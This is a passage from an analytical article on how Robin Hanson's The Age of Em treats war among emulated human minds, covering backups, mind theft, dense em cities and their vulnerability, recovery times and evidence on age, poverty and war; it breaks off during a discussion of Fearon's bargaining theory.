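# War between emulated minds in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

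## The em scenario and where war comes into it

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future in which computer copies of human minds, which he calls ems, do nearly all of the world's work. Most of the book concerns jobs, cities, law and family life among ems, but a short passage is about war. Hanson considers whether ems would fight more or less than people do now, given that they can keep stored copies of themselves and live packed into a handful of enormous cities.

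Hanson gives reasons to expect more war and reasons to expect less, and he forecasts neither peace nor constant war. His reasons all depend on how copying works, how fast ems think, what they earn and where they live.

### Copies, clans and speeds

An em (short for "emulation") is a computer model of a particular human brain. As Hanson defines it in the book's first chapter, an em is made by scanning a brain to record its cells and their connections, then building a model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, it thinks and behaves much as the original person would. An employer could talk to it and persuade it to take a job.

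Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them. Engineers can copy an em and apply a limited set of tweaks, but they cannot turn it into another kind of mind. So ems stay recognisably human. They get tired, feel pride and shame, and have friends, lovers and bosses. Because of this assumption, Hanson can later use evidence about when humans fight to reason about em wars.

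Since an em is software, copying one takes only a spare machine. The copy begins with the same memories, skills and temperament as the em it came from, and the two then diverge. Hanson calls the set of all copies descended from one human a clan. The em population runs to many billions and perhaps trillions, yet most of it belongs to about a thousand clans, each descended from a person unusually well suited to em work. Clans do much that families no longer do for us, including taking legal responsibility for their members' actions, pooling money, bargaining over wages and acting together in politics.

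At any given moment, most ems are spurs, which are copies made for a short task, often a few hours of work, that then end or retire to a much slower speed. Using spurs cuts the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, but whatever the spur learned is lost. Hanson expects ems to be calm about ending a spur, and to ask themselves whether they want to remember the afternoon rather than whether they should die. In a war, soldiers who think this way would not treat the loss of one recent copy as we treat a death.

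An em runs faster on a faster computer, and the cost rises in proportion to its speed, over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical em is a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human. Any account of this world must therefore distinguish objective time, which an ordinary clock measures, from subjective time, which an em experiences.

For a kilo-em, one objective day is 1,000 subjective days, or about two years and nine months. One objective hour is about six weeks. If an armed convoy needed a full day to reach an em city (an example that is not Hanson's), the kilo-ems inside would experience nearly three years in which to argue about what to do.

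### Wages, growth and cities

If a job pays well above what it costs to run an em, somebody can profit by copying a qualified em and offering its labour for slightly less, and others can then do the same. Nobody has to wait twenty years for a new worker to grow up, and talent is never scarce, because copies of the best worker in a field can fill a million jobs at once. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen close to the cost of the hardware and the energy, cooling, space and communication lines it needs.

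Hanson estimates that once competing ems descend from a thousand scanned humans and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages should be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Economists call such wages "Malthusian", after the theory that population grows until incomes sink to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disputes much else in the book, accepts this part. Writing at Econlib, he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it will hold once minds can be copied like software.

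Most ems are poor in the sense that they can barely afford to exist while working half or more of their waking hours. They do not go hungry or cold, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual realities. Their poverty also depends on nobody restricting the supply of copies. Hanson allows that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks this would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. If governments did achieve it, ems would be less poor, and any case for war that rests on poverty would be weaker.

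The em economy doubles about every month, a figure Hanson estimates in two ways. The first starts from the time today's factories need to produce their own mass in goods, because factories in the em world can make workers as quickly as machines. The second extends a historical trend. Human economic capacity doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, so a new era's economy might double in weeks or months. Hanson admits that the second method relies on poorly understood regularities and only a few data points.

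A month lasts about 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, so an economy that doubles monthly grows by less than one per cent per subjective year. (The arithmetic is an illustration, but Hanson also says that growth looks slow to typical ems.) A career that lasts a subjective century takes about five weeks of objective time. The whole era may last only one or two objective years before something stranger replaces it, but those years feel like millennia to typical ems.

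Almost all of this happens in a few tall, hot, crowded cities, because ems gain from working close together. Ordinary humans live far from these cities and get most of their income from investments in the em economy. In a passage Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson suggests that nations and cities would merge, leaving only a few huge nations that mattered. If so, the sides in an em war would probably be these huge city-states.

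Caplan doubts the merger. He thinks robot-like ems might produce free-trade zones but not unified nations, especially if the era lasts only a couple of years. The objection about duration is weaker than it looks, since kilo-ems would have about two thousand subjective years in two objective ones to redraw their borders. His free-trade argument is harder to dismiss, because cities that trade freely have less need to merge, and it is not obvious that size alone would turn them into states.

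### One scenario, and the odds on it

Hanson assumes that brain emulations exist and are cheap, then asks what standard social science implies about a world that contains them. He works out a single "baseline" scenario in detail, which others can use to develop variations. He picks the most likely option when there clearly is one, but when several seem about equally likely, he tends to pick the simplest to analyse, so he usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, reports that Hanson rates the scenario as the most likely one if uploading occurs. That is a little too strong, because Hanson chose many of the details for simplicity.

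Hanson builds his argument from hundreds of short inferences and checks that the results fit together. A typical one is that people in poor nations today value hard work, religion and authority more than people in rich nations do, and ems are poor, so ems probably lean toward those values too.

A step like this gives the direction of an effect but not its size. That is tolerable when every consideration points the same way. The considerations about war point in different directions, so a reader who wants to know which outweigh the others has to find the sizes elsewhere.

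Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as putting the chance that events unfold exactly as described at "much less than one in a thousand". Hanson still expects the analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If we treat these lower bounds as exact and suppose that the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, we can infer a chance of about one in three that the assumptions hold, though this is not Hanson's own estimate.

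These odds apply to the book as a whole, not to any particular claim about war. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Hanson for *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, took the book less as a pointed forecast than as a model of how to do serious futurism. Sandberg mentions the familiar worry that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. He suggests looking for the smallest changes in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome, and one of his examples is "what would it take to make lives precious?" That is a good question to ask about war, because so much depends on how little an em loses when one copy ends.

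A key assumption of the scenario is that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. *Researcher Returns Diminish* argued that at past rates of progress they should need centuries to reach it. AI has since moved far ahead of brain emulation, which makes the scenario much less likely but does not affect whether the argument about war follows from it. Hanson still defends the scenario in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, arguing that it stays relevant even if working ems collect only 10% of world income soon after they appear.

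### The passage on war

War has one section in the chapter "Conflict". It comes after two sections on inequality and one on redistribution, and before sections on nepotism and fake experts. Most of the chapter is about economic questions of how ems divide things up and whom they favour.

Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, found that the book's longest description of em wars fills two and a half pages, 250 to 252, and thought this far too little for a subject that could make the em future much nastier than Hanson supposes. Those page numbers are from the June 2016 hardback. A revised paperback followed in June 2018, with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

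Elsewhere in the book, war appears mostly as history. Hanson says foraging bands had violence between individuals but did not wage war. Farming led to war because people who settled densely in one place could both trade with their neighbours and attack them. War also went along with property in land, goods, wives and slaves. Rates of death from war have fallen ever since farming began. Hanson counts peacefulness among the traits that have changed a great deal from era to era without any consistent direction. His list of traits that change greatly in the em era includes health, fertility, mobility, work, sex and planning horizons, but not peacefulness.

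Hanson's long list of adjectives for how individual ems are likely to differ from us includes both "peaceful" and "battle-tested". Neither word is strong evidence about whether em societies would fight wars, since peaceful individuals can live in states that go to war.

In his summary of the chapter, Hanson offers four considerations about war and does not add them up:

- Ems are poorer than we are, which suggests more war.
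- Ems are older than we are, in subjective years, which suggests less war.
- Em cities are big, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones.
- Ems need not fear death, but they would fear the destruction that war brings.

The first three are tendencies of whole populations, and one could in principle check them against human history. The fourth concerns what a single em stands to lose in a war. Human history offers no evidence on this, because no human soldier has ever had a backup, a stored copy of the mind that could be run again.

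## What backups save and what they do not

Ems need not fear death because a machine can save the state of an em's mind to storage. If an attack later destroys the hardware the em is running on, somebody can load the saved state onto another machine and start it. The restored em has its memories up to the save but none from after it.

In *If Uploads Come First*, which set out much of the em scenario 22 years before the book, Hanson (1994) thought that restoring minds from backups would bring near immortality to those who could afford it. Restoration works only if the backup is recent, the attack has spared it, and a machine is free to run it, and a war threatens all three conditions.

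### How much an em loses

Hanson estimates that ems can afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes, which for a kilo-em is every 0.3 objective seconds. If a single rack of hardware burns, the ems on it lose at most about five subjective minutes of memory.

An attack that destroys the whole city destroys a backup in the next building along with the original. Only copies outside the city help, and those may be older. Suppose copies leave the city once every objective hour. A kilo-em restored elsewhere loses up to 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days. If the attack comes at a random moment, the average loss is half that. Sending copies every objective minute would cap the loss at about 17 subjective hours.

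The volume of data is a bigger obstacle to frequent copies than distance. A signal travelling at the speed of light covers 1,000 kilometres in about three milliseconds, which feels like three seconds to a kilo-em. In the 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs about 10^15 bits of fast memory. If a city of a billion ems sent out a full copy of each one every hour, its links would have to carry nearly 3 × 10^20 bits per second. Sending only what had changed since the last copy would reduce this, perhaps by a lot. But ems also have a reason to send copies rarely, since a thief could intercept any copy they send.

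The fastest ems would lose the most subjective time. Hanson expects em speeds to fall into classes about eight times apart, with managers among the faster ems. With hourly backups, a manager one class above the kilo-ems could lose eleven months. Hanson also thinks the body that feels natural to an em shrinks as its speed rises, so a soldier in a human-sized robot body would run at human speed and lose only an hour. Hourly backups would therefore protect the infantry much better than the general staff, who might wake with no memory of the crisis that led to the attack.

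### Whether ems would mind ending

Hanson compares the end of an em to deleting software, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey's review of the book for Reason. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program can be an enormous loss, but erasing one of many copies is a very small one. Similarly, losing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, but losing a copy that split off a few hours ago is usually a small one.

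That explains why an em could take a relaxed view of its own end, and the 1994 essay argues that most ems would. Suppose an em can make a copy for a venture that will probably fail but might pay very well. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Ems who think of this as death decline. Others think it is about as bad as getting drunk and forgetting a party, and they accept. Successful ventures pay for more copies, so after many rounds most ems descend from those who accepted. Hanson's argument requires only that some of the first people scanned hold this view and that it be profitable, not that it be right about personal identity.

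Bailey is not convinced. He argues that every copy and spur would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, and that resistance to being ended "seems like a huge potential source of conflict". But he concedes that a spur gets only the energy and computing time its task requires, so it has little opportunity to work out how to avoid erasure.

The selection argument has a gap that favours Bailey. A spur that comes to dread its end leaves no copies to inherit the dread, and the em that made it remembers only having agreed to make it. So selection acts strongly against ems who refuse to make spurs, but it acts against dread at the end only when the dread harms the clan, such as through bad work or a refusal to stop. That may be enough to prevent conflict in an office.

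Bailey's answer to his own objection does not cover soldiers, because an army has to give them energy, computing time and weapons. A soldier who has been out of contact for a month also has a month of experience that exists nowhere else, rather than a few hours. Hanson's claim about death is plausible for an em with a recent backup, but less so as the backup ages.

Hanson made recent backup a condition in 1994, when he wrote that "recently backed-up upload soldiers needn't fear death" ("upload" was then his word for an em). When these soldiers died, their commanders would lose bodies and brains but keep the soldiers' experience and skills. Hanson saw this as the general fall in the cost of labour, applied to armies, and thought it had little bearing on whether attack is cheaper than defence or on how fast a country can arm relative to its economic growth.

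### Stored minds and running minds

Hanson does not explain in his chapter summary why ems would still fear the destruction that war brings even with backups, but one reason follows from the economics of hardware. A stored mind earns and experiences nothing until somebody runs it, and the supply of hardware limits how many minds can run at once.

Suppose a city has just enough hardware to run 100 million kilo-ems, all with up-to-date backups somewhere safe. If an attack destroys 40% of the hardware, no mind is lost, but only 60 million can still run at 1,000 times human speed. Because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, the city could instead run all 100 million at 600 times human speed. Either way, its inhabitants do 40% less thinking and work.

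If the surviving economy still doubled every month, replacing the lost hardware would take about 22 objective days. A kilo-em that kept running would experience those days as about 61 years, while one in storage would skip them. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the attack spared the factories, buildings and cooling pipes.

An em with a perfect backup also could not count on being run again, and might wait a very long time. Most ems earn little more than their hardware costs, and a shortage of hardware would push up rents. The owners of the surviving machines would make the most money by running the most productive stored minds, including several copies of the same one.

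Retired ems would be especially vulnerable to a collapse or a big revolution, which Hanson says could kill them. They run slowly and cheaply, so he thinks their lifespans depend mainly on how stable em civilisation is.

### Copies that die for their lineage

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) greatly extends the idea that ems might not mind ending. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

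To build a loyal workforce from copies of one em, somebody tests copies in staged situations, inspects the emulation software for signs of disloyalty, and saves a version that passes. Fresh copies of that version do the work. Each agrees to be deleted after a short time, before experience can change its loyalties, and a new copy of the saved version replaces it. A government could staff an entire army and police force this way.

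Members of a superorganism need not believe that they survive deletion. Shulman points out that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He also cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives. Shulman notes that the question was about a person's future self, not copies who live side by side. It also involved no loss of memory, so the survey is weak evidence about soldiers and old backups.

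Shulman then applies the idea to war. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first completely destroys the other but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants care about their individual survival, the attack is a disaster for them, because each faces a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss is no worse than everyday deletion, because it can build new hardware with the spoils of war and refill it with copies.

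Shulman may be right about the minds, but he reaches his conclusion about the hardware too quickly. A first strike that completely destroys the other power may leave little to take. An attacker reduced to a tenth of its former size would need about 3.3 months to regrow at one doubling a month. Any third power that had stayed out of the war would grow tenfold in that time.

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that evolution should favour values that are roughly logarithmic in the returns from any short period. On a logarithmic scale, losing 90% of one's wealth is as bad as multiplying it by ten is good. Hanson does not apply this to war there, but if we do, a lineage could lose one copy in a million without much concern and still dread an attack that destroyed most of its copies and machines together.

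Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He quotes the war example and accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but he disputes how far it requires shared values. He says that teams and firms often enforce a lot of loyalty but nations manage much less, and that keeping values aligned across a large system may take a lot of resources.

He also thinks that relying on brief copies of a single em would slow innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An em can agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it will end, before the copy exists.

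This is more convincing for an economy than for a battle. A soldier ordered to fight to its certain end has little to lose by breaking a contract, unless its clan is penalized for the breach. But Hanson's point about scale counts against Shulman's example. The attacker in that example is an entire power that acts as one superorganism, whereas an em city in the baseline scenario contains many clans. A clan that lost nearly all its members in the city would have little reason to take comfort in another clan's survival.

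### Stolen minds

Ems worry less than we do about death, but most worry a lot about mind theft. Hanson lists torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments among its dangers. In the 1994 essay he imagined pirates who steal one copy of an em and torture millions of illicit copies into working as slaves. By the time he wrote the book, he thought low em wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. In a war, then, a thief would probably gain more from an em's secrets than from its labour.

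An enemy who stole a copy of an officer could question it, restart it from the same state and try again until something worked, even if the copy stayed silent, lied or died as a human prisoner might. Hanson also expects simulations that ems cannot tell from reality, some designed to extract secrets, so the captors could stage a debriefing in what looked like the officer's own headquarters.

The theft would also endanger the rest of the officer's clan. Hanson thinks clans could use statistics about similar copies to coach their members. An enemy that ran enough copies of one officer could use the same method to predict what a general from that clan would do.

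Backups are a liability as well as a protection, because every copy outside the city is one more thing to guard. Encryption helps, but the key has to be stored somewhere. A key kept only in the city is lost if the city is destroyed, and a thief may get both the key and the backup if they are stored together.

In 1994 Hanson expected ems to be somewhat paranoid about having their minds stolen. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and without strong cryptography they would be wary of travelling as transmitted data. A soldier with a recent backup might well choose self-destruction over capture, since the soldier would lose a few minutes or hours of memory but keep their mind out of enemy hands.

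How often attackers succeed would depend on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the overall risks of brain emulation are closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. In their view, emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise geopolitics if cycles are easy to steal. They tentatively favour developing the technology openly because the computers may turn out to be defensible, but they warn that openness could be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable.

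Ems need computer hardware to run. Attackers who broke into a city's computers could shut down the residents and run their own ems in their place, leaving the equipment intact. Backups elsewhere would preserve the residents' minds but would not give them anywhere to run. Hanson lists more difficult computer security among the variations on his baseline scenario. In that variation, fear of war's destruction would restrain attackers much less, because they could take the hardware without breaking it.

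## Why dense em cities are exposed in war

An attacker who cannot take over a city's computers through the network has to capture or wreck them physically. In Hanson's scenario this is easier than today, because most of the world's computers, and so most of its people, are in a handful of places.

### Why ems crowd together

People and firms produce more when they are close together, an effect economists call agglomeration. Suppliers are nearer, employers find the right worker sooner, and ideas spread faster. Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) gives figures for today's cities. When a city's population doubles, output per person tends to rise by about 10%. Per person, the larger city also has 21% more patents, 11% less road and 9% less electrical cable, but 12% more crime, 17% more AIDS cases and 34% higher congestion costs.

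In the farming era, crime, disease and transport costs kept most people in the smallest towns. In rich nations today, cities of any given size together hold about as many people as cities twice as large. Hanson expects ems to concentrate even more, because congestion would largely disappear. Ems can attend virtual meetings without moving, and those who need to move can usually travel down a communication line.

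Congestion matters this much because it affects people besides the drivers stuck in it. Brookings' *Poor mobility limits productivity benefits of cities* describes research finding that each extra driver harms firms and people across the city by weakening agglomeration.

Hanson also thinks crime and disease would harm ems less, since well-designed computers can be very secure. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan asks why computer viruses couldn't harm ems as germs harm us. They might, but computer viruses spread across an ocean almost as easily as across a street, so they give ems little reason to live apart.

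Hanson guesses that an em community would have about a trillion members. He had already reached this figure on other grounds, he writes in *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, when he noticed a historical pattern that gives the same answer. The size of each era's communities has been roughly the square of the previous era's, going from bands of a few dozen to villages of about a thousand to cities of about a million. Three eras are weak evidence of a pattern, but if the figure is even roughly right, a world of "perhaps trillions" of ems would have only a few cities.

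### The 15-kilometre limit

Once congestion is gone, the speed of light is the main limit on how far apart ems can live and still work together easily. Hanson says ems can meet well in virtual reality when signal delays are shorter than their reaction times, which for kilo-ems means within 15 kilometres of each other.

The figure follows from a human reaction time of about 0.1 seconds. A kilo-em reacts a thousand times faster, in 0.1 milliseconds. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go 15 kilometres and come back. In a city 15 kilometres across, any two kilo-ems can talk as if they were in the same room. (Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which would bring the limit down to about ten kilometres.)

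Faster ems have to be closer together to hold meetings. A manager running at 8,000 times human speed would have to stay within about two kilometres of colleagues at the same speed, while an em at human speed could meet with someone 15,000 kilometres away. Hanson expects city centres to hold the faster ems and those with the most interconnected tasks, though the very fastest would often be on the outskirts. A bomb in the centre would therefore harm a city's managers more than its ordinary workers.

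Ems might protect themselves by slowing down and spreading out, but Hanson thinks ems slower than kilo-ems would suffer because their jobs would change before their careers ended. At a hundred times human speed, the limit is 150 kilometres, so a city could cover a hundred times as much ground as a kilo-em city. A subjective century at that speed lasts an objective year, in which the economy would double twelve times.

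### Doubts about the clustering

Ems would be much harder to bomb if they did not crowd together. In his review for the journal *Futures*, Baum found the evidence for crowding strained. The book cites a popular article on Amazon's large data centres to support its claim that the economic benefits of cities would continue among ems. Baum accepts that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but points out that this doesn't follow from the size of Amazon's buildings.

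Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that he was surprised anyone would doubt that ems would cluster in cities, which he calls "a quite safe prediction". He has taught urban economics, and he thinks economists understand in some detail what concentrates economic activity and what disperses it. Travel congestion, one of the main forces against concentration, falls greatly for ems, while most of the forces favoring it stay strong.

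Baum is right about the citation, but Hanson's case doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that economists have measured agglomeration only among humans, who eat lunch together and can change jobs without moving house. Caplan says telecommuting has done little so far to produce larger cities, and he asks whether being virtual wouldn't remove most of the social reasons to live near others.

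Fast ems have a reason to cluster that human telecommuters lack, even if they never meet in person. A human on a video call barely notices whether the other person is ten kilometres away or a thousand, but a kilo-em talking to somebody a thousand kilometres away would wait about seven subjective seconds for each reply. That delay is fine for letters and contracts but would make it miserable to argue about a design.

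Some evidence also links easier travel to crowding. *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density* concludes that self-driving cars and other innovations that reduce the time lost to travel seem likely to complement urban living, provided they don't add too much traffic. Virtual meetings eliminate almost all of that lost time and add no traffic.

These points don't determine how large the cities would be. Slow ems could live almost anywhere, and kilo-ems could form a hundred separate clusters, each 15 kilometres across. Hanson's case for only a handful of cities depends on the gains from size continuing to grow in cities much larger than any that now exist.

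### What a few bombs could do

In Hanson's em city, racks of computer hardware fill about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. The pipes bring in rivers of iced water, which may leave close to boiling, in which case the hardware is about as hot. The city's heat also drives hot air into tall clouds overhead. Builders assemble the structures quickly from modular units and join them in a lattice so that they resist wind together, but these buildings withstand earthquakes less well than ours.

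Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that if uploads all lived in a few giant cities, "just a few big bombs could knock out the entire population". He thought fast minds might handle existing dangers such as nuclear weapons better than we do, but that this new vulnerability could outweigh the improvement, and he called the balance murky.

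According to the University of Illinois course lectures *Physics/Global Studies 280* (2026), a one-megaton nuclear explosion produces a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch above normal and winds of 160 miles an hour 4 miles away. A circle of that radius covers about 130 square kilometres. A city 15 kilometres across covers about 177, so one such bomb over the centre would expose nearly three-quarters of the city to at least that pressure, and four well-placed bombs would expose all of it.

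At four bombs per city, destroying five such cities would take twenty bombs. That is a small fraction of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each until it expired in February 2026. Baum's "few" is therefore about right for one city and close for the whole em world. An attacker would have to hit every city to destroy the entire population, and even then backups stored elsewhere could preserve many of the minds.

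These distances are for ordinary buildings in the open air, and the lectures' damage maps are for wood-framed structures. Nobody knows how a solid block of racks and water pipes would behave, though it might do better than a town of houses. A megaton is 10^15 calories, enough to heat ten million tonnes of water from freezing to boiling. If our 15-kilometre city averaged 100 metres in height and water filled half its volume, it would hold nearly nine billion tonnes, far more than the bomb could bring to the boil. The packed machinery near the explosion would also shield some of what lay behind it.

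It might also do worse, because a city can stop working while most of its hardware survives. The Illinois lectures list an electromagnetic pulse among the effects of a nuclear explosion. The pulse carries much less than 1% of the explosion's energy, but ems run on the electronics it could damage. Power lines and cooling pipes are also easy to break. Hanson explains in *City Travel Scaling* that branching pipes can bring fluid from outside a city to nearly every point inside it, at a cost that rises only with the logarithm of the city's size. This makes such dense cities possible. But a branching system has large trunk pipes, and an attacker who cut them could deprive whole districts of cooling without hitting any computers.

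Kilo-ems think fast enough to have some time to react, and they can vary their speed, so if their district lost its cooling, they could slow down before it overheated. They would survive, but they would lose years of life and work in a long shutdown.

A city could reduce all these risks by splitting up. By Hanson's figure for today's cities, a city that split into ten distant towns would lose about 27% of its output per em, since a tenfold fall in size is about 3.3 halvings. (This calculation and the others about damage are illustrations, not Hanson's.) Few ems earn enough to afford such a loss, and firms in the scattered towns would struggle against competitors that had stayed together. An em who moves out bears the whole cost of moving, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, because the city becomes a less attractive target. Most ems would probably stay unless a government forced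 or paid them to leave.

### How long rebuilding would take

An economy that doubles every month should recover quickly in calendar time. To illustrate with a formula that is not Hanson's, suppose a war destroys a fraction f of a city's capital and the rest grows at the usual rate. After t months the city has (1 − f) × 2^t of its former capital. It regains its old size when this equals one, at t = log2(1/(1 − f)).

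| Capital destroyed | Objective months to regrow | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 13 |
| 50% | 1 | 83 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 277 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 553 |

Today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so by the same formula we would need fifteen years to replace half our capital. An em city would need only a month, but its typical residents would experience that month as most of a long career. Replacing nine-tenths of the city's capital would take 3.3 months, which to them would be longer than the United States has existed. That is also a large part of the em era if the era lasts only one or two objective years.

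The formula probably makes recovery look too easy. It assumes that any kind of capital can make more of any other kind, but a city that lost its only factory for some essential component might not grow at all until somebody replaced that factory. Surviving factories would also lose many of their customers and suppliers, because these would be nearby and destroyed in the same attack. Hanson expects production to be very local, since moving goods even across a city seems slow to kilo-ems.

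A smaller city would also lose some of its agglomeration gains. If growth slowed in line with output per person, again assuming a 10% change per doubling of city size, a city that lost nine-tenths of its capital and population would need about 3.9 months to recover instead of 3.3. That adds almost fifty subjective years, which matters to the residents but doesn't change the overall conclusion. Investors in undamaged cities might shorten the recovery by lending heavily to a place with cheap land and skilled minds ready to run.

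In Baum's case, f equals one and the formula has no answer, because nothing is left to grow. If one of five equal cities disappeared, the other four could replace the lost fifth of the world's capital in about ten objective days. If all five disappeared, rebuilding would depend on any equipment outside the cities and on the ordinary humans who live far from them.

### Fewer small wars, more big ones

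Hanson writes in his chapter summary that big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He doesn't explain why there, but counting accounts for much of it. Five hundred independent cities form 124,750 pairs that could fight, while five cities form only ten. Disputes that would have been between small cities would instead arise within a big one, where a single government can try to settle them. But if the cities are equal in size, a war between two of the five would involve 40% of the world, compared with 0.4% for a war between two of the five hundred.

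Counting pairs of states supports "fewer small wars" better than "more big ones". Larger states make each war larger, but they could also fight so rarely that big wars became no more common than before. That depends on how often a given pair fights, which the count doesn't measure.

Ancient history provides a partial test of whether a few large powers keep the peace better than many small ones. In *Democracy, Hegemony, and War*, Adamson and Koyama (2017) assembled a dataset of 908 battles in the ancient world between 600 and 30 BCE. For each decade, they measured how concentrated territory was among the major empires by adding the squares of their shares. One empire holding everything would score 1, and five equal ones would score 0.2. If a few large powers did keep the peace better, decades with higher scores should have had fewer battles.

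The raw data showed no relationship between concentration and the number of battles. Once Adamson and Koyama allowed for a steady trend over time, more concentrated decades had more battles. By their estimates, a rise of 0.1 in the concentration score goes with roughly 9% or 18% more battles, depending on how they measured the shares. They are rightly cautious about this result, because allowing for a trend is a mistake if Rome's rise helped cause that trend. Battles that didn't involve Rome became less common as Rome expanded.

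In the century beginning in 300 BCE, the most frequent opponents were two great powers, Rome and Carthage, with 89 battles. In the century beginning in 100 BCE, when Rome had beaten most of its rivals, the most frequent opponents were both Roman, with 69 battles. Merging many em cities into a few might similarly move some wars inside cities, where the two sides would share the same pipes.

Among Greek city-states, pairs in the largest size class fought about five times as often as pairs in the smallest, but historians wrote more about large cities. When Adamson and Koyama controlled for size and distance, they found no statistically significant link between fighting and the difference in size between two cities.

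The dataset can't fully test Hanson's claim because it counts battles rather than measuring the size of wars, and it probably leaves out many minor tribal and local conflicts. Hanson expects such small wars to become rarer, so their decline could have gone unrecorded. Still, the ancient evidence does count against the idea that a world of a few great cities would be peaceful simply because there were few of them.

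## Whether em cities would go to war

Hanson expects poverty to push ems toward war and age to hold them back. The evidence about age is the better of the two.

### Old minds

*World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* (Hanson 2001), written fifteen years before the book, describes research by Christian Mesquida and Neil Wiener on young men and war. They compared the number of men aged 15 to 29 per 100 men aged 30 or over with the number of soldiers killed in combat. Across 88 countries between 1980 and 1993, those with relatively more young men tended to have far more combat deaths. The same pattern appeared in civil wars, in the former Soviet republics and in 12 tribal societies. It also held after separate controls for wealth, inequality, democracy and population density. Mesquida and Wiener propose that a relative abundance of young males most reliably explains when groups of men fight.

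Hanson estimated from their graph that a drop of ten in the ratio cuts a country's median war deaths by a factor of two to three. The world average ratio was on course to fall from 77 in 1990 to 47 in 2020, so he predicted that war casualties might fall by 30 to 50% or more per decade. Russia and Ukraine, both old countries by this measure, have since fought one of the deadliest wars in decades, a large exception that does not by itself disprove the statistical tendency.

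Most working ems have lived between 50 and a few hundred subjective years, and em children are rare, so the em ratio would be close to zero. If we extend Hanson's slope from a ratio of 47 to zero, the median death toll falls by a factor of between 26 and 175. These estimates, which are not Hanson's, are unreliable because no human population has ever had a ratio near zero.

Whether the effect carries over to ems depends on why young men fight. In 2001 Hanson guessed that evolution left them with a tendency to seek mates, and the resources that attract mates, by any means available when older men do not restrain them. Ems reproduce by copying, so fighting for mates would gain them little at any age, though the urge might persist. If the cause lies in young bodies, experience may not remove it. An em scanned at 30 who has since lived 70 subjective years has a century of memories, but its emulated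 brain need not have aged as a biological one does. Hanson does expect older ems to prefer peace to excitement, because older people do.

An em government would also never run short of young soldiers, because it could store one fierce twenty-year-old and run a million copies. An old population would therefore make peace more likely only if the old ems decided whether to fight.

### Poor workers in rich cities

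The link between poverty and war is less certain. In the book, Hanson reports that income and peace both rose during the industrial era. But in his 2001 essay, he cited William Eckhardt's estimate that the twentieth century had by far the most war deaths per head of the last fifty centuries. Earlier centuries also had plenty of young men but were much poorer, so Hanson suggested that "perhaps both wealth and youth make war more likely". If that is right, poor ems should fight less.

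Poor countries today suffer many civil wars, but they also often have weak governments. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites research by James Fearon and David Laitin suggesting that weak political institutions make a state particularly vulnerable to civil war. Hanson expects em rulers to be strong, so an em city could have very low wages without having a weak government.

Other links between poverty and war look more likely to hold for ems. *The puzzle of war* attributes the decline in large wars between states partly to the higher value people now place on life. Ems with low wages and recent backups would presumably care less about losing one copy. Culture may matter too. Hanson expects poor ems to lean toward traditional values, including patriotism, honour and respect for hierarchy. Farmers held similar values and prized bravery in war.

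But ems differ from poor people of the past. Hanson puts their ability at the level of Olympic medallists and heads of state, and their cities contain most of the world's productive machinery, whereas a poor farming village had little for an army to burn. An em city combines cheap soldiers with expensive property, and we can learn little about that combination from historical comparisons between rich and poor societies.

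### Bargaining instead of fighting

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so a theory of war has to explain why they did not make a deal. The political scientist James Fearon set out this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two players can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

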